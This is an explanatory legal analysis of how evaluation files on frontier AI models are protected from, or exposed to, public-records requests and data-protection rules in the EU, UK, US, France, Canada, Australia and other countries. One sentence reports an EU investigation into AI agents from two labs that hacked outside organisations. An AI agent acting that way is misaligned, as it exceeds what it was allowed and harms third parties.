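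Article 9 forbids the Commission from disclosing business secrets and other confidential information in documents it obtained for the proceedings, unless Article 8 or the AI Act allows it. The Commission can require a company to mark its secrets and justify each claim, and may treat the material as non-confidential if the company doesn't respond. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object. The Commission must then give reasons and set a release date at least a week after notifying the company, which leaves it a little time to go to court.

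However, Article 9(1) covers only information obtained for proceedings that the Commission has opened with a view to a possible fine. Article 5 lets the Commission use its investigative powers, including model evaluations, before it opens such proceedings. Many evaluations will probably find nothing that justifies a fine, and Article 9(1) would then never apply to them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, as Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission then asked both companies how many incidents had occurred,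 how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The answers could be sensitive even if the Commission never opens proceedings to fine either company.

Information from an evaluation that leads to no further steps still has some protection. Article 78 applies at every stage, officials have a duty of professional secrecy, and the exceptions in Regulation 1049/2001 remain available. But the developer cannot rely on the specific ban in Article 9(1) or, perhaps more importantly, on an argument that EU courts have found persuasive in other fields.

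### Mergers and medicines

That argument comes from competition law. Agrofert, a minority shareholder in Unipetrol, asked the Commission for every unpublished document from its review of PKN Orlen's takeover of Unipetrol. The General Court, the lower of the two main EU courts, annulled the Commission's refusal because officials had not examined the documents one by one. The Commission appealed to the Court of Justice, which gave its judgment in 2012 (*Commission v Agrofert Holding*, available on BAILII).

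The Court of Justice held that neither the access regulation nor the merger regulation takes priority, so judges have to apply each in a way that is compatible with the other. Merger law makes companies give the Commission sensitive information and, in return, limits who can see it and how it can be used. If the public could get it through an access request, companies would lose that protection. The Commission could therefore presume, without examining each document, that releasing documents it had exchanged with the companies would harm their commercial interests and its investigations.

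The presumption still applied after the Commission had closed the case. The judges reasoned that the information could remain commercially sensitive and that companies might cooperate less if they expected publication later. A requester can rebut the presumption by showing that a particular document falls outside it or that an overriding public interest requires release. Agrofert's losses as a shareholder didn't count as such an interest.

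However, the Commission lost on its internal documents. It had relied on the exceptions for decision-making and legal advice, but the merger decision was already final, so the court required specific reasons for withholding each document.

The court applied the same presumption to another merger file in *Commission v Editions Odile Jacob* (2012). Judge Koen Lenaerts writes in *Speaking Notes* that, under the two rulings, the Commission need not examine such documents individually. The court later extended the presumption to cartel files. According to lexgo.be's *The Court of Justice allows the Commission to rely on general presumptions*, this made it much easier for the Commission to refuse access.

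Drug companies have been less successful. PTC Therapeutics and MSD had given the European Medicines Agency (EMA) toxicology reports and a clinical study report to get medicines approved. After approval, the agency decided to release the reports with some passages removed. The companies sued, arguing that the agency should have presumed every page confidential. *Clinical Trial Data Are Presumptively Confidential, Opines EU Advocate General* (Kelly and Ewert, 2019) reported that Advocate General Hogan, an adviser to the court, took a similar view of clinical trial data.

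The judges disagreed with him. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), they held that an institution may rely on a presumption but can always examine the documents individually instead. They also held that a company objecting to release must identify the sensitive passages and explain how disclosure would harm it. It must do this before the agency decides, because the court judges the decision on the information the agency had at the time. PTC's general warnings that competitors might misuse the data were not enough.

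Some drug data can still be withheld after the ruling. In a later case about BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine, the General Court let commercial interests prevail over disclosure of technical data, according to Chambers' *EU General Court technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed*, though an appeal was pending.

The merger and medicine cases can be reconciled because the Commission wanted to keep the documents secret in *Agrofert*, whereas EMA wanted to release them in the medicine cases. An institution can use a presumption of confidentiality to withhold documents, but a company cannot use it to stop an institution from releasing documents it has examined and found harmless to disclose. Whether an AI developer's documents stay secret therefore depends partly on whether the AI Office wants to release them.

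### The lie-detector case

The case closest to AI testing concerns iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project. It tested technology intended to detect lies by analysing travellers' faces as they answered questions before entering the EU. Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist and member of the European Parliament, asked the European Research Executive Agency for the project's documents. In 2019 the agency released some of them in part and refused the rest.

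In 2021 the General Court partly annulled that decision, according to *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm De Bandt. It found that the agency had not fully examined the request for documents about the project's authorisation and had released too little about how the project was carried out. But the court accepted that the agency could withhold some documents to protect commercial interests, and it found no overriding public interest in releasing them.

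Breyer appealed on that last point and lost in 2023. The Court of Justice agreed that publicly funded research on new technology could create a real public interest in access, but held that this general ground was not enough. It also left in place the finding that publishing the project's results would satisfy scientific and media interest in the project.

Breyer won part of the argument about fundamental rights. The General Court had reasoned that the participants were legally obliged to respect those rights. The Court of Justice held that the obligation didn't prove that they had complied, and couldn't justify refusing access to documents that would let the public check. This didn't change the outcome because the General Court had given other sufficient reasons.

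A requester could make the same point about AI developers. The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to manage serious risks, but that doesn't show that they comply. An evaluation that found a model dangerous while its developer was advertising it as safe would support an overriding public interest much more strongly than general curiosity about publicly funded research would.

### Should the Commission presume that evaluations are confidential?

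The Commission could make a good case for extending the merger presumption to AI evaluations. The AI Act compels developers to provide information and, like merger law, imposes a duty to keep it secret. Under the implementing regulation, even an accused developer gets only controlled access to the file. It would be odd if a rival with no right to see that file could get it through a public access request.

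The implementing regulation also supports treating an evaluation as part of an investigation. Article 10 lists requests for model access among the steps the Commission takes for its investigation or proceedings, and such steps restart the time limit for imposing a fine. A practical argument for this treatment is that testing may generate so many transcripts that officials would struggle to review each one within a few weeks.

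The case is much weaker for evaluations that never lead to proceedings. *Agrofert* relied on detailed rules about who could see the merger file and what they could do with the information. Articles 8 and 9 contain similar rules, but these apply only when a formal case exists, while Article 78 imposes a general duty and refers back to other EU law. A requester could also point out that an AI evaluation is more like a toxicology report than a merger filing, because evaluations and toxicology reports both concern whether a product is safe for the public.

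The public interest in AI evaluations also goes beyond the scores. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers decide what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing without having to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy of those choices. A presumption covering the whole file would make the choices harder for outsiders to see.

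The presumption in *Agrofert* covered documents exchanged with companies, and item B, the AI Office's report, is an internal document. But in that case the Commission defended its internal merger papers only under the exceptions for decision-making and legal advice. It could defend an AI report as commercially sensitive or as part of an investigation, and the court didn't decide whether the presumption would then apply.

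A court would probably accept a presumption against disclosing developers' documents once the Commission has opened proceedings, and might well accept one earlier, during an investigation. But the Commission would probably have to justify withholding each passage of the AI Office's own report on a model that passed its tests and is now on sale.

### Items A to E at the AI Office

When the AI Office has tested the model itself, item A is the best protected part of the commercial material. The technical description falls under the commercial-interests exception and Article 78, and officials may be able to rely on a presumption instead of examining it line by line. The developer should still mark the sensitive passages and explain the harm when it submits them. The companies in the medicines cases lost partly because they had not given the required explanations.

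To withhold item B, the Commission has to show that releasing the scores would harm the developer's commercial interests or an investigation. That should be easy before launch and harder afterwards. The developer may have trouble helping to show this, because the Commission's duty to consult applies to third-party documents and this report is the Commission's own. If the AI Office disabled logging, the developer may not know what the report contains.

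If a developer learns in time of a decision to release the report, it can ask the General Court to annul the decision, as PTC and MSD did with EMA's decisions. The UK Act gives companies no comparable appeal.

Parts of a formal Commission decision about a model may become public even if the evidence behind it stays secret. In 2014 the General Court partly upheld a challenge by the logistics company Schenker, which wanted documents about an air cargo cartel, according to Mondaq's *EU General Court partially upholds appeal against Commission decision*.

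In item C, the privacy exception can protect the names of testers and participants, in accordance with EU data-protection law. The Commission could cite public security to withhold successful attacks, and could protect reusable test questions by arguing that publishing them would spoil future investigations. Long, uneventful transcripts are harder to withhold unless a presumption covers the whole set.

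Item D probably has its strongest protection under EU law. An unfixed weakness that would help someone attack computer networks falls under the public security exception, which is absolute. The Commission therefore doesn't have to apply a public interest test, as in Britain, or describe the danger as a business loss, as in the United States. Once the developer fixes the weakness, the security argument weakens and the Commission may have to rely on commercial harm instead.

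The exception for international relations could cover much of item E. It is absolute, and courts review its use lightly, but the Commission must still explain why disclosure would damage relations with the partner. Such damage is plausible if a document frankly discusses another government's testing methods, but much less so if it is an email about meeting times.

### A report from Washington or London

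If CAISI or AISI did the testing and sent its report to the Commission, the Commission has "received" the document and the access regulation applies. The partner government is a third party, so the Commission must consult it unless it is clear whether the document should be disclosed. An objection from the US government would not bind the Commission, but it would be strong evidence that disclosure would harm relations with the United States.

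This makes the EU copy of an unclassified American report better protected from disclosure than the British copy. Both the Commission and the Cabinet Office could refuse to release the report to protect international relations, but only the Cabinet Office would also have to weigh the public interest. EU law also protects the developer's commercial interests, even if the developer never dealt with the AI Office.

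Classified reports get stronger protection. Article 9 of the access regulation covers documents, including those from non-EU countries, that carry one of the top three classification levels under the institution's rules and protect essential interests of the EU or a member state. The Commission needs the originator's consent to release such a document or even list it in its public register. Neither US nor British access law gives a foreign sender such a clear veto. A report that merely says "confidential" on its cover doesn't qualify, and an American classification might not be enough either, because the document also has to meet the European conditions.

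### If a French body holds the copy

When a member state's testing institute holds the file, national access law applies instead of Regulation 1049/2001, and the result can differ.

France's AI testing institute, INESIA, is a partnership of existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computing research institute Inria. It has no separate legal personality, so a requester would apply to the body that holds the document. The French Code of Relations between the Public and the Administration covers documents that public bodies produce or receive in their public service work. It excludes unfinished documents, as well as papers that prepare a decision the authority has not yet made.

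French law protects business secrecy, which includes technical processes, economic and financial information, and commercial or industrial strategy. The protection doesn't depend on who wrote the document, so it can cover secrets in both items A and B. A document containing such secrets is available only to the person concerned. The developer might therefore be able to obtain a French report about its own model even if a journalist couldn't.

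The French code also protects defence secrets, foreign policy, public security and the security of public bodies' information systems, which would help with items D and E. Unlike the EU regulation, it has no general clause allowing an overriding public interest to defeat business secrecy, so it is more favourable to developers on that point. If the protected passages can be separated from the rest of a document, officials must still release the rest.

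A requester who is refused a document must go to CADA, an independent commission, before suing in an administrative court. CADA's opinions do not bind the authority, so a requester who gets a favourable one may still not receive the document.

The rules also depend on who sent France the report. If the AI Office did, Article 5 of Regulation 1049/2001 requires the French authority to consult the Commission or refer the request to it, unless it is clear whether the report should be disclosed. Article 5 doesn't cover a report that came directly from CAISI. Article 78 of the AI Act may not cover it either, because it binds a French body only when that body is involved in applying the act, and testing a model for the Network may not count. If neither applies, France would have to protect the American report under its own exemptions for foreign policy, security and business secrecy.

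France has more say than the United States or Britain over whether the Commission discloses the unclassified reports they send it. Under Article 4(5) of the access regulation, a member state can ask the Commission not to disclose documents from that state without its prior agreement. The Court of Justice has held that this is not an unlimited veto and that the state must base its objection on the regulation's exceptions. CAISI and AISI are entitled only to consultation.

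## How data-protection rules limit sharing and release

Item C of the specimen file, the transcripts and logs, contains personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines this as information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and Britain kept a close copy, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU. The definition doesn't cover companies, so a finding that embarrasses a developer is not personal data, but a log that names one of its engineers is.

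Personal data can get into a log in several ways. Testers sign in under their own names. Studies of whether a model helps novices with a task, such as a laboratory procedure, record what each participant asked and did. Testers may reuse real conversations in which users told a model about their illnesses or debts. A model can also reproduce details from its training data unprompted, such as a stranger's home address.

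Deleting the names from a log doesn't always stop it from being personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. A novice's prompts and the marks testers gave look very similar. They remain personal data for the institute even if the log identifies the novice only by number, as long as the institute keeps the list that matches numbers to people.

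### Names in a public-records request

In the EU, the requester has to justify asking for a name. In *Bavarian Lager* (2010), the Court of Justice tied the privacy exemption in Article 4(1)(b) of Regulation 1049/2001 to data-protection law. A beer company had asked the Commission for the record of a meeting. Officials released it without the names of five people who had attended in confidence and had either objected or could not be reached. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees privacy in the EU institutions, took the company's side. According to its *Review of relationship between transparency and data protection more urgent* (2010), the EDPS wanted names withheld only if releasing them would harm privacy. The court instead held that data-protection law applies whenever a document contains personal data, and that the company should have shown why it needed the names.

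The current rule, set out in Better Regulation's *Article 9 Transmissions of personal data to recipients established in the Union*, still requires a private requester to show that they need the data "for a specific purpose in the public interest". If release might harm the person named, the institution must also weigh the competing interests.

Some requesters have met this test. In July 2024 the General Court ruled on a request for the names of the officials who had negotiated the EU's COVID-19 vaccine purchases. Each official had declared that they had no conflict of interest, but nobody could check those declarations without the names (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024). The ruling may not be final. In a June 2026 opinion, an advocate general treated the Commission's power to refuse these names as a point the higher court still had to clarify (Court of Justice of the European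 Union, 2026). Someone who suspected that an outside expert testing a model for the AI Office had financial ties to its developer could make a similar argument for disclosing the expert's name. The argument seems unlikely to work for the name of a study participant.

The Commission has also withdrawn the wider access it granted in 2001 to people with no link to the EU. According to the Commission's *Privacy statement*, its December 2024 rules limit the right of access to people the regulation itself covers. The journalist in London would therefore now need EU citizenship or a colleague inside the EU. A requester living outside the EU receives the personal data in a document only if the release also meets the rules on transfers abroad.

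Section 40 of the UK Act requires officials to withhold personal data about anyone other than the requester if releasing it to the public would break data-protection principles. Officials usually ask whether there is a legitimate interest in disclosure, whether disclosure is necessary to serve that interest, and whether the person's rights outweigh it. A junior tester can expect more anonymity than a senior AISI official who approved a report, and a volunteer whom AISI promised anonymity has a stronger claim than either.

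FOIA's wording is more favorable to requesters. Exemption 6 covers personnel, medical and "similar" files, and applies only if disclosure would be a "clearly unwarranted" invasion of privacy. Courts weigh that invasion against the public's interest in learning how the government does its work. In *Department of State v. Ray* (1991), the Supreme Court let the State Department delete the names of Haitians from reports of interviews American officials held with them in Haiti. The department had released the rest of the reports, and the Court thought the names would add little. CAISI could likewise delete the names of study participants, including British ones, and release the rest of a report.

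CAISI's testers have less protection, because federal personnel rules make most civil servants' names and job titles public, with exceptions for some sensitive posts. The US government could therefore release an American tester's name while the Cabinet Office withheld it from an identical log.

### Asking for one's own data

People can also obtain parts of a file by asking for their own personal data. Article 15 of both the GDPR and the UK GDPR entitles anyone to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, through what British lawyers call a subject access request. The UK Freedom of Information Act exempts requesters' own data, so they have to use this route instead. The organisation normally has a month to reply and can take two more for complex requests. A similar right applies to EU institutions, including the AI Office.

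Unlike public-records laws, the right to request one's own personal data also applies to private companies. A participant in a novice study could ask AISI for their own prompts and marks, and ask the developer for any data about them that AISI had shared. Someone whose address appeared in a model's output could also ask AISI for that passage, provided AISI could find it.

The right covers the person's data, not the whole document. In a 2023 case about an Austrian credit agency, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to a faithful copy of their data, and to entire documents only where they need them to exercise their rights. The candidate in *Nowak* had no right to the exam questions. A participant would get very little of item B and almost certainly none of item D. Institutes can also remove information that would expose other people or trade secrets, and British law has further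 exemptions for national security and some research. Still, recipients can generally publish what they get unless they agreed not to. A dozen participants who pooled their replies could reconstruct a fair amount of one study.

The US Privacy Act of 1974 gives a narrower right, mainly to citizens and permanent residents.

### Sending personal data to another government

Before sending item C abroad, an institute covered by the GDPR or the UK GDPR needs a legal basis for sharing it and a lawful means of transfer, which depends on the destination. A government institute can usually rely on its public tasks as the legal basis, but it must not send more than the purpose requires.

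Personal data can flow freely from the EU to a country whose protection the Commission has judged adequate. The Commission renewed its adequacy decisions for the UK on 19 December 2025 (Wahl, 2026, *Commission Renewed Adequacy Decisions for Data Transfers to the UK*). They last until 27 December 2031, and the Commission plans to review them after four years (European Commission, 2025). A French laboratory can therefore send transcripts to AISI without extra data-protection safeguards. The AI Office can too, but the AI Act's separate conditions on confidential information still apply to it.

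The EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023 covers American organisations that certify that they follow its principles, but the United States as a whole has no adequacy finding. A British extension lets UK organisations use the framework too. The framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

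Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the US body that hears surveillance complaints is not independent, and that US intelligence agencies collect data in bulk without enough safeguards. The court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. He appealed on 31 October (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025), and Duball reported on 19 November 2026 that the appeal was still pending.

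The framework faces another threat from *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the framework, and the EU requires independent oversight. The privacy campaign group noyb, whose *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) counts 259 places where the European Commission's approval of the framework relies on the FTC, called on the Commission to withdraw that approval. Officials from both sides said at the conference Duball covered that the framework remains sound.

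The outcome of these disputes hardly affects transfers to CAISI, because the framework has never covered US government agencies. The ICO's *How does the UK Extension to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework work?* explains that only businesses regulated by the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation can join, and lists government agencies and departments among those excluded. The framework could matter if AISI sent logs to an American developer certified under it.

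AISI could use a treaty or another binding agreement between public bodies instead. According to the ICO's *What is a legally binding and enforceable instrument?*, the agreement must give people enforceable rights and effective remedies. A memorandum of understanding is also allowed if the ICO authorises it and it includes enforceable rights. In both cases the sender must check that protection won't be materially lower after the transfer. A memorandum that only promises cooperation on testing wouldn't be enough. CAISI may also struggle to offer British participants enforceable rights because the Privacy Act mostly excludes foreigners.

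Without a safeguard of this kind, AISI needs an exception. The ICO's *What are the exceptions?* rules out consent for public authorities exercising their public powers, so AISI could not rely on study participants signing a form to agree to the transfer. It could still claim that a transfer is necessary for important reasons of public interest, provided that UK law recognises that interest.

The ICO illustrates this exception with a British financial firm that sends records to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The firm has a legal duty to cooperate with overseas regulators, the SEC keeps the documents in strict confidence, and the firm judges each request separately. AISI could match the last two conditions, but the first is harder because no statute requires it to share test results with CAISI. According to JD Supra, the ICO also said in a letter to the SEC about such transfers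 that companies should first try to put a proper safeguard in place and should avoid large-scale or systematic transfers. On that reasoning, a single batch of logs about an urgent danger has a decent chance of qualifying, but a monthly feed does not.

British law also has a national-security exemption that can lift the transfer rules where necessary. It could cover a transcript about attacks on power stations, but not routine tests.

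### When a coded log stops being personal data

An institute can avoid much of this by pseudonymising the log: replacing names with codes and keeping the key. The Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025 that whether coded data is still personal data can depend on who holds it.

After Banco Popular Español collapsed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors and sent some of them to a consultancy. The board had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people, according to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. The EU Court of Justice held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. Whether the comments are personal data for anyone other than the board depends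 on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the author, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*.

The same log can therefore be personal data in London and anonymous in Washington. It is anonymous in Washington only if CAISI has no realistic way of identifying the people in it, and CAISI may well have one. For example, CAISI staff who hold weekly calls with the same four testers may recognise "Tester 3" from the working hours or the style of the prompts.

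A sender still has data-protection duties after coding the log. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the court assessed the duty to inform people about the recipients of their data from the sender's viewpoint at the time of collection. An institute that expects to share a novice study with foreign partners should therefore tell participants about them at the start.

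The case concerned that duty to inform, not transfers abroad, so it isn't certain that a log that is anonymous for the recipient is fully exempt from the transfer rules. The ruling applied the EU institutions' data-protection regulation, but the GDPR has identical definitions, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*. British courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

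### Sending CAISI 5,000 transcripts

Suppose AISI wants to send CAISI 5,000 test transcripts so that CAISI can check AISI's scoring, and a search finds that 40 of them name individuals. Of these, 20 name testers, 12 name participants in a novice study, 5 reuse real users' conversations, and 3 contain a stranger's personal details that the model recited.

AISI first has to recheck the other 4,960 transcripts, because a search for names misses people identified only by a number or description. Data-protection rules don't prevent it from sharing transcripts in which a script questions the model and no person appears, or the total scores for all 5,000.

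AISI can replace each name with "tester" in the 20 transcripts that name testers. CAISI then can't check whether one unusually skilled person accounted for most of the successful attacks, but this matters only if CAISI wants to know that.

The 12 from the novice study need more care. CAISI has to know which sessions belong to the same person, or it will count one participant's three attempts as three independent results and overstate how precise the study was. AISI can use a consistent code for each participant and describe their experience in broad bands, but should remove employers, ages and remarks about their lives. CAISI then has to trust AISI's judgement that the participants were novices.

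In the 5 user conversations, the personal material is often the prompt itself. AISI could paraphrase it, but if CAISI ran the new version and got a different answer, it wouldn't know whether the model or the wording caused the difference. Leaving these transcripts out is probably better.

Redaction removes the most from the 3 recitations. AISI has to delete both the address and the name in the prompt, since CAISI could otherwise ask the model the same question and get the address. That leaves only AISI's statement that the model gave a private person's correct address, which CAISI can't verify.

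Even if AISI left out all 40 transcripts, the overall pass rate could change by at most 0.8 percentage points. The effect on one part of the evaluation could be much larger. If the test for leaked personal details consisted of only 6 transcripts, CAISI would lose half of it. CAISI could avoid this by sending its analysis code to AISI in London, which can run it on the full set and return only the totals.

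The law would be an obstacle to AISI sending the 40 transcripts intact, unless the ICO had authorised an arrangement with CAISI or an exception applied. Refusing to send any of the 5,000 because the set "contains personal data" would be caution rather than a legal necessity. The ICO told the SEC in a letter that the GDPR is not a barrier to international transfers, according to Mondaq's *The ICO offers guidance on personal data transfers to the SEC*. Some caution is still sensible, because a search of 5,000 transcripts will probably miss something. Once the set is in Washington, a journalist can request it under FOIA, and CAISI's officials could apply Exemption 6 to a missed name only if they noticed it themselves.

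## What happens to confidentiality as a result passes through more countries

A result that AISI sends only to Washington comes under one extra public-records law. But the Network has ten members. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* treats all of them as possible recipients of findings too dangerous to publish, such as an account of how testers defeated a model's safeguards. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) recommended more restraint. It proposed that the British and American institutes share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others and judge the rest case by case.

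Governments also share information bilaterally. In May 2026, Australia and Britain agreed to exchange information on emerging AI capabilities and risks, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). In June 2026, AISI published a joint statement with Germany, although Germany has no seat of its own in the Network.

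### Where each institute sits

Six of the ten members do this work inside a central government body. The US CAISI is in the Commerce Department, and the EU's AI Office is in the European Commission. Britain's AISI was part of DSIT until the government's 2026 reorganisation moved it to the Cabinet Office. Canada's federal industry department leads the Canadian AI Safety Institute, also abbreviated CAISI. Australia's institute is a branch of its industry department, and Kenya joined the Network through its information ministry.

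The Canadian institute also funds outside research through CIFAR, a research charity. The access law does not list CIFAR, so people probably can't use it to request CIFAR's files unless the department has copies. Joint tests with foreign partners are government projects, so the department should hold those records.

The other four members are less straightforward. France's INESIA is spread across several existing bodies. Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency separate from the ministries and subject to a different records law. South Korea opened its institute in 2024 inside the government-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Singapore gave the role to a centre at Nanyang Technological University.

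### Canada

Section 13 of Justice Canada's *Access to Information Act* (1985) requires federal institutions to refuse to release information they obtained in confidence from a foreign government. Officials don't have to show that release would cause harm, and there is no public interest test. They may release the information only if the government that supplied it consents or makes it public.

The institution still has to prove that it received the information in confidence. According to *Section 13* (2008), an archived guide for investigators from the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada, the proof can be an explicit condition, a formal confidential channel or, rarely, content so obviously secret that both sides must have understood it was confidential. The Privy Council Office, the prime minister's department, failed to prove this when it tried to withhold two words from 1988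 intelligence papers on climate change. It gave no details of what the foreign government had sent or how, and the commissioner ordered release in *Privy Council Office (Re)* (2026).

Section 13 protects the contents of a foreign report better than the fact that the report exists. In *Classified Judgment and Reasons* (2026), the Federal Court of Canada ruled on the historian Alan Barnes's challenge to deletions from old intelligence records. One deleted sentence disclosed that the CIA gave Canadian officials the names and passport numbers of Canadians with visas for China. The judge held that section 13 didn't apply, because a Canadian had written the sentence and it revealed none of the names or numbers.

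A Canadian email about the arrival of a report from Washington might therefore be open to release, even though the report isn't. This could matter a lot to a developer that hasn't announced its model. The department could argue that Canada's cooperation with the CIA was already public knowledge, whereas the test of a secret model is not.

Canada's own letters to a partner come under section 15, which covers harm to international affairs. That exemption is optional, and to use it the government needs evidence that the likelihood of harm is well above a mere possibility. In the Barnes case, the government argued that releasing the titles of reports from the 1970s could damage relations with its intelligence allies. The judge found the evidence too general, partly because the Canadian agency that intercepts communications had not objected.

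The act treats Canada's own test results very differently. Section 20 protects companies' trade secrets and confidential commercial or technical information, but an institution can't use it to withhold the results of a government institution's product testing unless the testing was done as a paid service for an outside client. The institution must also explain its testing methods in writing when it releases the results.

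Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI model is a "product" under section 20, though it probably would count as one. If it does, the Canadian institute could not withhold its scores just because they would hurt the developer's sales. It would need another ground, such as security. The rule covers testing by Canadian institutions, so it does not apply to a report that CAISI wrote in Washington.

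### Australia

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has already released ministerial briefings on its AI safety institute under the Freedom of Information Act 1982, with the exemptions marked on the deleted passages, so the act evidently covers the institute's records. One briefing, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), includes a plan to begin in-house testing of advanced models by the end of April 2026.

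Section 33(b) of Australia's *Freedom of Information Act 1982* (AustLII, 1982) exempts information that a foreign government or one of its authorities communicated in confidence. According to *FOI Guidelines Part 5 Exemptions* (2024) from the OAIC, the country's information regulator, the exemption depends on whether both sides understood the information to be confidential when it was sent. That understanding can be informal, and the exemption still applies if the information later stops being secret. Marking the information "confidential" doesn't prove that the understanding existed.

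No public interest test applies. Australian officials may still release an exempt document if no other law forbids it, but Canadian officials need the sender's consent or prior publication.

Section 33(b) can also cover the parts of Australia's replies that restate what the partner said in confidence. For the rest of a reply, the department would have to show probable damage to security, defence or international relations. OAIC cites a case in which ordinary correspondence between health regulators, showing only that they had consulted each other, did not meet this test. Emails between two testing institutes about meeting dates look similar.

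If Australia did the testing, section 33(b) would not cover its own findings. It could still use section 47, which protects trade secrets and information that would lose commercial value if disclosed. Section 45 covers information whose release would breach confidence, so it fits the developer's documents better than the institute's scores. Neither section has a public interest test. A bill to amend the act passed the lower house in November 2025, but the Senate dropped it from its agenda in March 2026, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025).

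### Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya

Japan's 2001 law on the records of incorporated administrative agencies covers the agency that hosts its institute. Article 5 exempts information whose release might damage trust with another country. It also exempts information that a company volunteered on condition of secrecy, unless disclosure is needed to protect life or health. Article 7 lets the agency release exempt information if it sees a particular public-interest need, but doesn't impose the kind of weighing that British law requires.

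South Korea's Official Information Disclosure Act covers many corporations created by statute, so it probably applies to the institute's host. Article 9 lets public bodies withhold diplomatic information if its release could seriously harm major national interests, a standard that would be hard to meet for routine test scores. Article 9 also protects business secrets, but not information needed to protect people's lives or health from a company's activities. Public bodies can choose not to use these exemptions.

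Singapore has no general public-records law, so a journalist there has no legal right to request the university's copy. Its Official Secrets Act can make unauthorised disclosure a crime. Singapore is the safest place to send a report if the only concern is compelled release.

Kenya's Access to Information Act 2016 covers the ministry but gives the right of access only to citizens. Section 6 limits access to information whose disclosure would undermine national security, and the Act defines this to include foreign government information with implications for national security. That could cover a report on cyberattacks, but probably not one on how well a model translates Swahili. A court can order release if the public interest outweighs the harm.

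### The same report in nine places

Suppose one institute tests a model and sends an unclassified report to a partner in confidence. The table compares how each recipient's law treats the partner's copy, which is part of item E of the specimen file. The American entry also shows what happens if US officials classify the report after it arrives.

| Holder | Does a records law cover the institute? | Main protection for the partner's report | Must officials withhold it? | Public interest test? | Sender's say |
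|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Exemption 4, uncertain; Exemption 1 if classified | Not under FOIA itself; classification rules forbid release | No | Notice and objection for confidential business information |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Section 27(2), without proof of harm | No | Yes | Consultation as good practice |
| European Union | Yes | Harm to international relations | Yes | No | Consultation unless the answer is clear; consent for some classified documents |
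| Canada | Yes | Section 13, without proof of harm | Yes, unless the sender consents or publishes | No | Consent |
| Australia | Yes | Section 33(b), without proof of harm | No | No | Consultation at the agency's choice |
| Japan | Yes | Harm to trust with another country | Generally | Agency may release for a particular public-interest need | No veto |
| South Korea | Probably | Serious harm to major national interests | No | No general test | No veto |
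| Singapore | No general law | No right of access to resist | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Kenya | Yes | National security, for some foreign information | Unclear | Yes, decided by a court | No veto |

### How the risk adds up

A small risk of release at each recipient can become substantial when there are many recipients. As an invented example, suppose each recipient has a 2 percent chance per year of having to release its copy, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that three recipients all keep the report secret for a year is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94.1 percent, so the chance of at least one release is about 5.9 percent. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one release is about 18.3 percent.

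If everyone keeps a copy for five years and the yearly risk stays the same, the figures rise to about 26 percent for three recipients and 64 percent for ten. The 2 percent is only illustrative, since nobody knows the true starting figure, and the risk will change as the model ages.

The risks of release in different countries are unlikely to be independent. An alarming news story about a model could prompt requests in several countries in the same week, and officials in each would probably ask the same sender what harm release would do. If the sender has no good answer, they could all have to release the report. This correlation can lower the chance of a first release. If ten holders each have a 2 percent risk, the chance that at least one releases the report is 18.3 percent when the risks are independent, but only 2 percent when the holders always reach the same result. In the second case,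 however, any release would mean that all ten release the report.

Assuming that every holder is equally risky is probably a bigger mistake. A requester can look for the country with the most open law, and Britain, the United States, Australia and Japan accept requests from almost anyone. Canada requires individuals who aren't citizens or permanent residents to be in the country, but a colleague there could make the request for them.

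If nine holders in the example instead each have a yearly risk of 0.2 percent and the tenth has a risk of 10 percent, the chance of at least one release in a year is about 11.6 percent. Without the tenth holder, it falls to 1.8 percent. The sender therefore learns much more about the risk by finding out which holder is likely to release the result than by counting recipients.

One release can also weaken claims of harm elsewhere. OAIC advises that releasing content that is already public is unlikely to cause damage, except after some leaks, when official release can do further harm. In the 1988 climate papers dispute, Canada's commissioner rejected several claims of harm partly because other government bodies had already released similar material without any evidence of damage.

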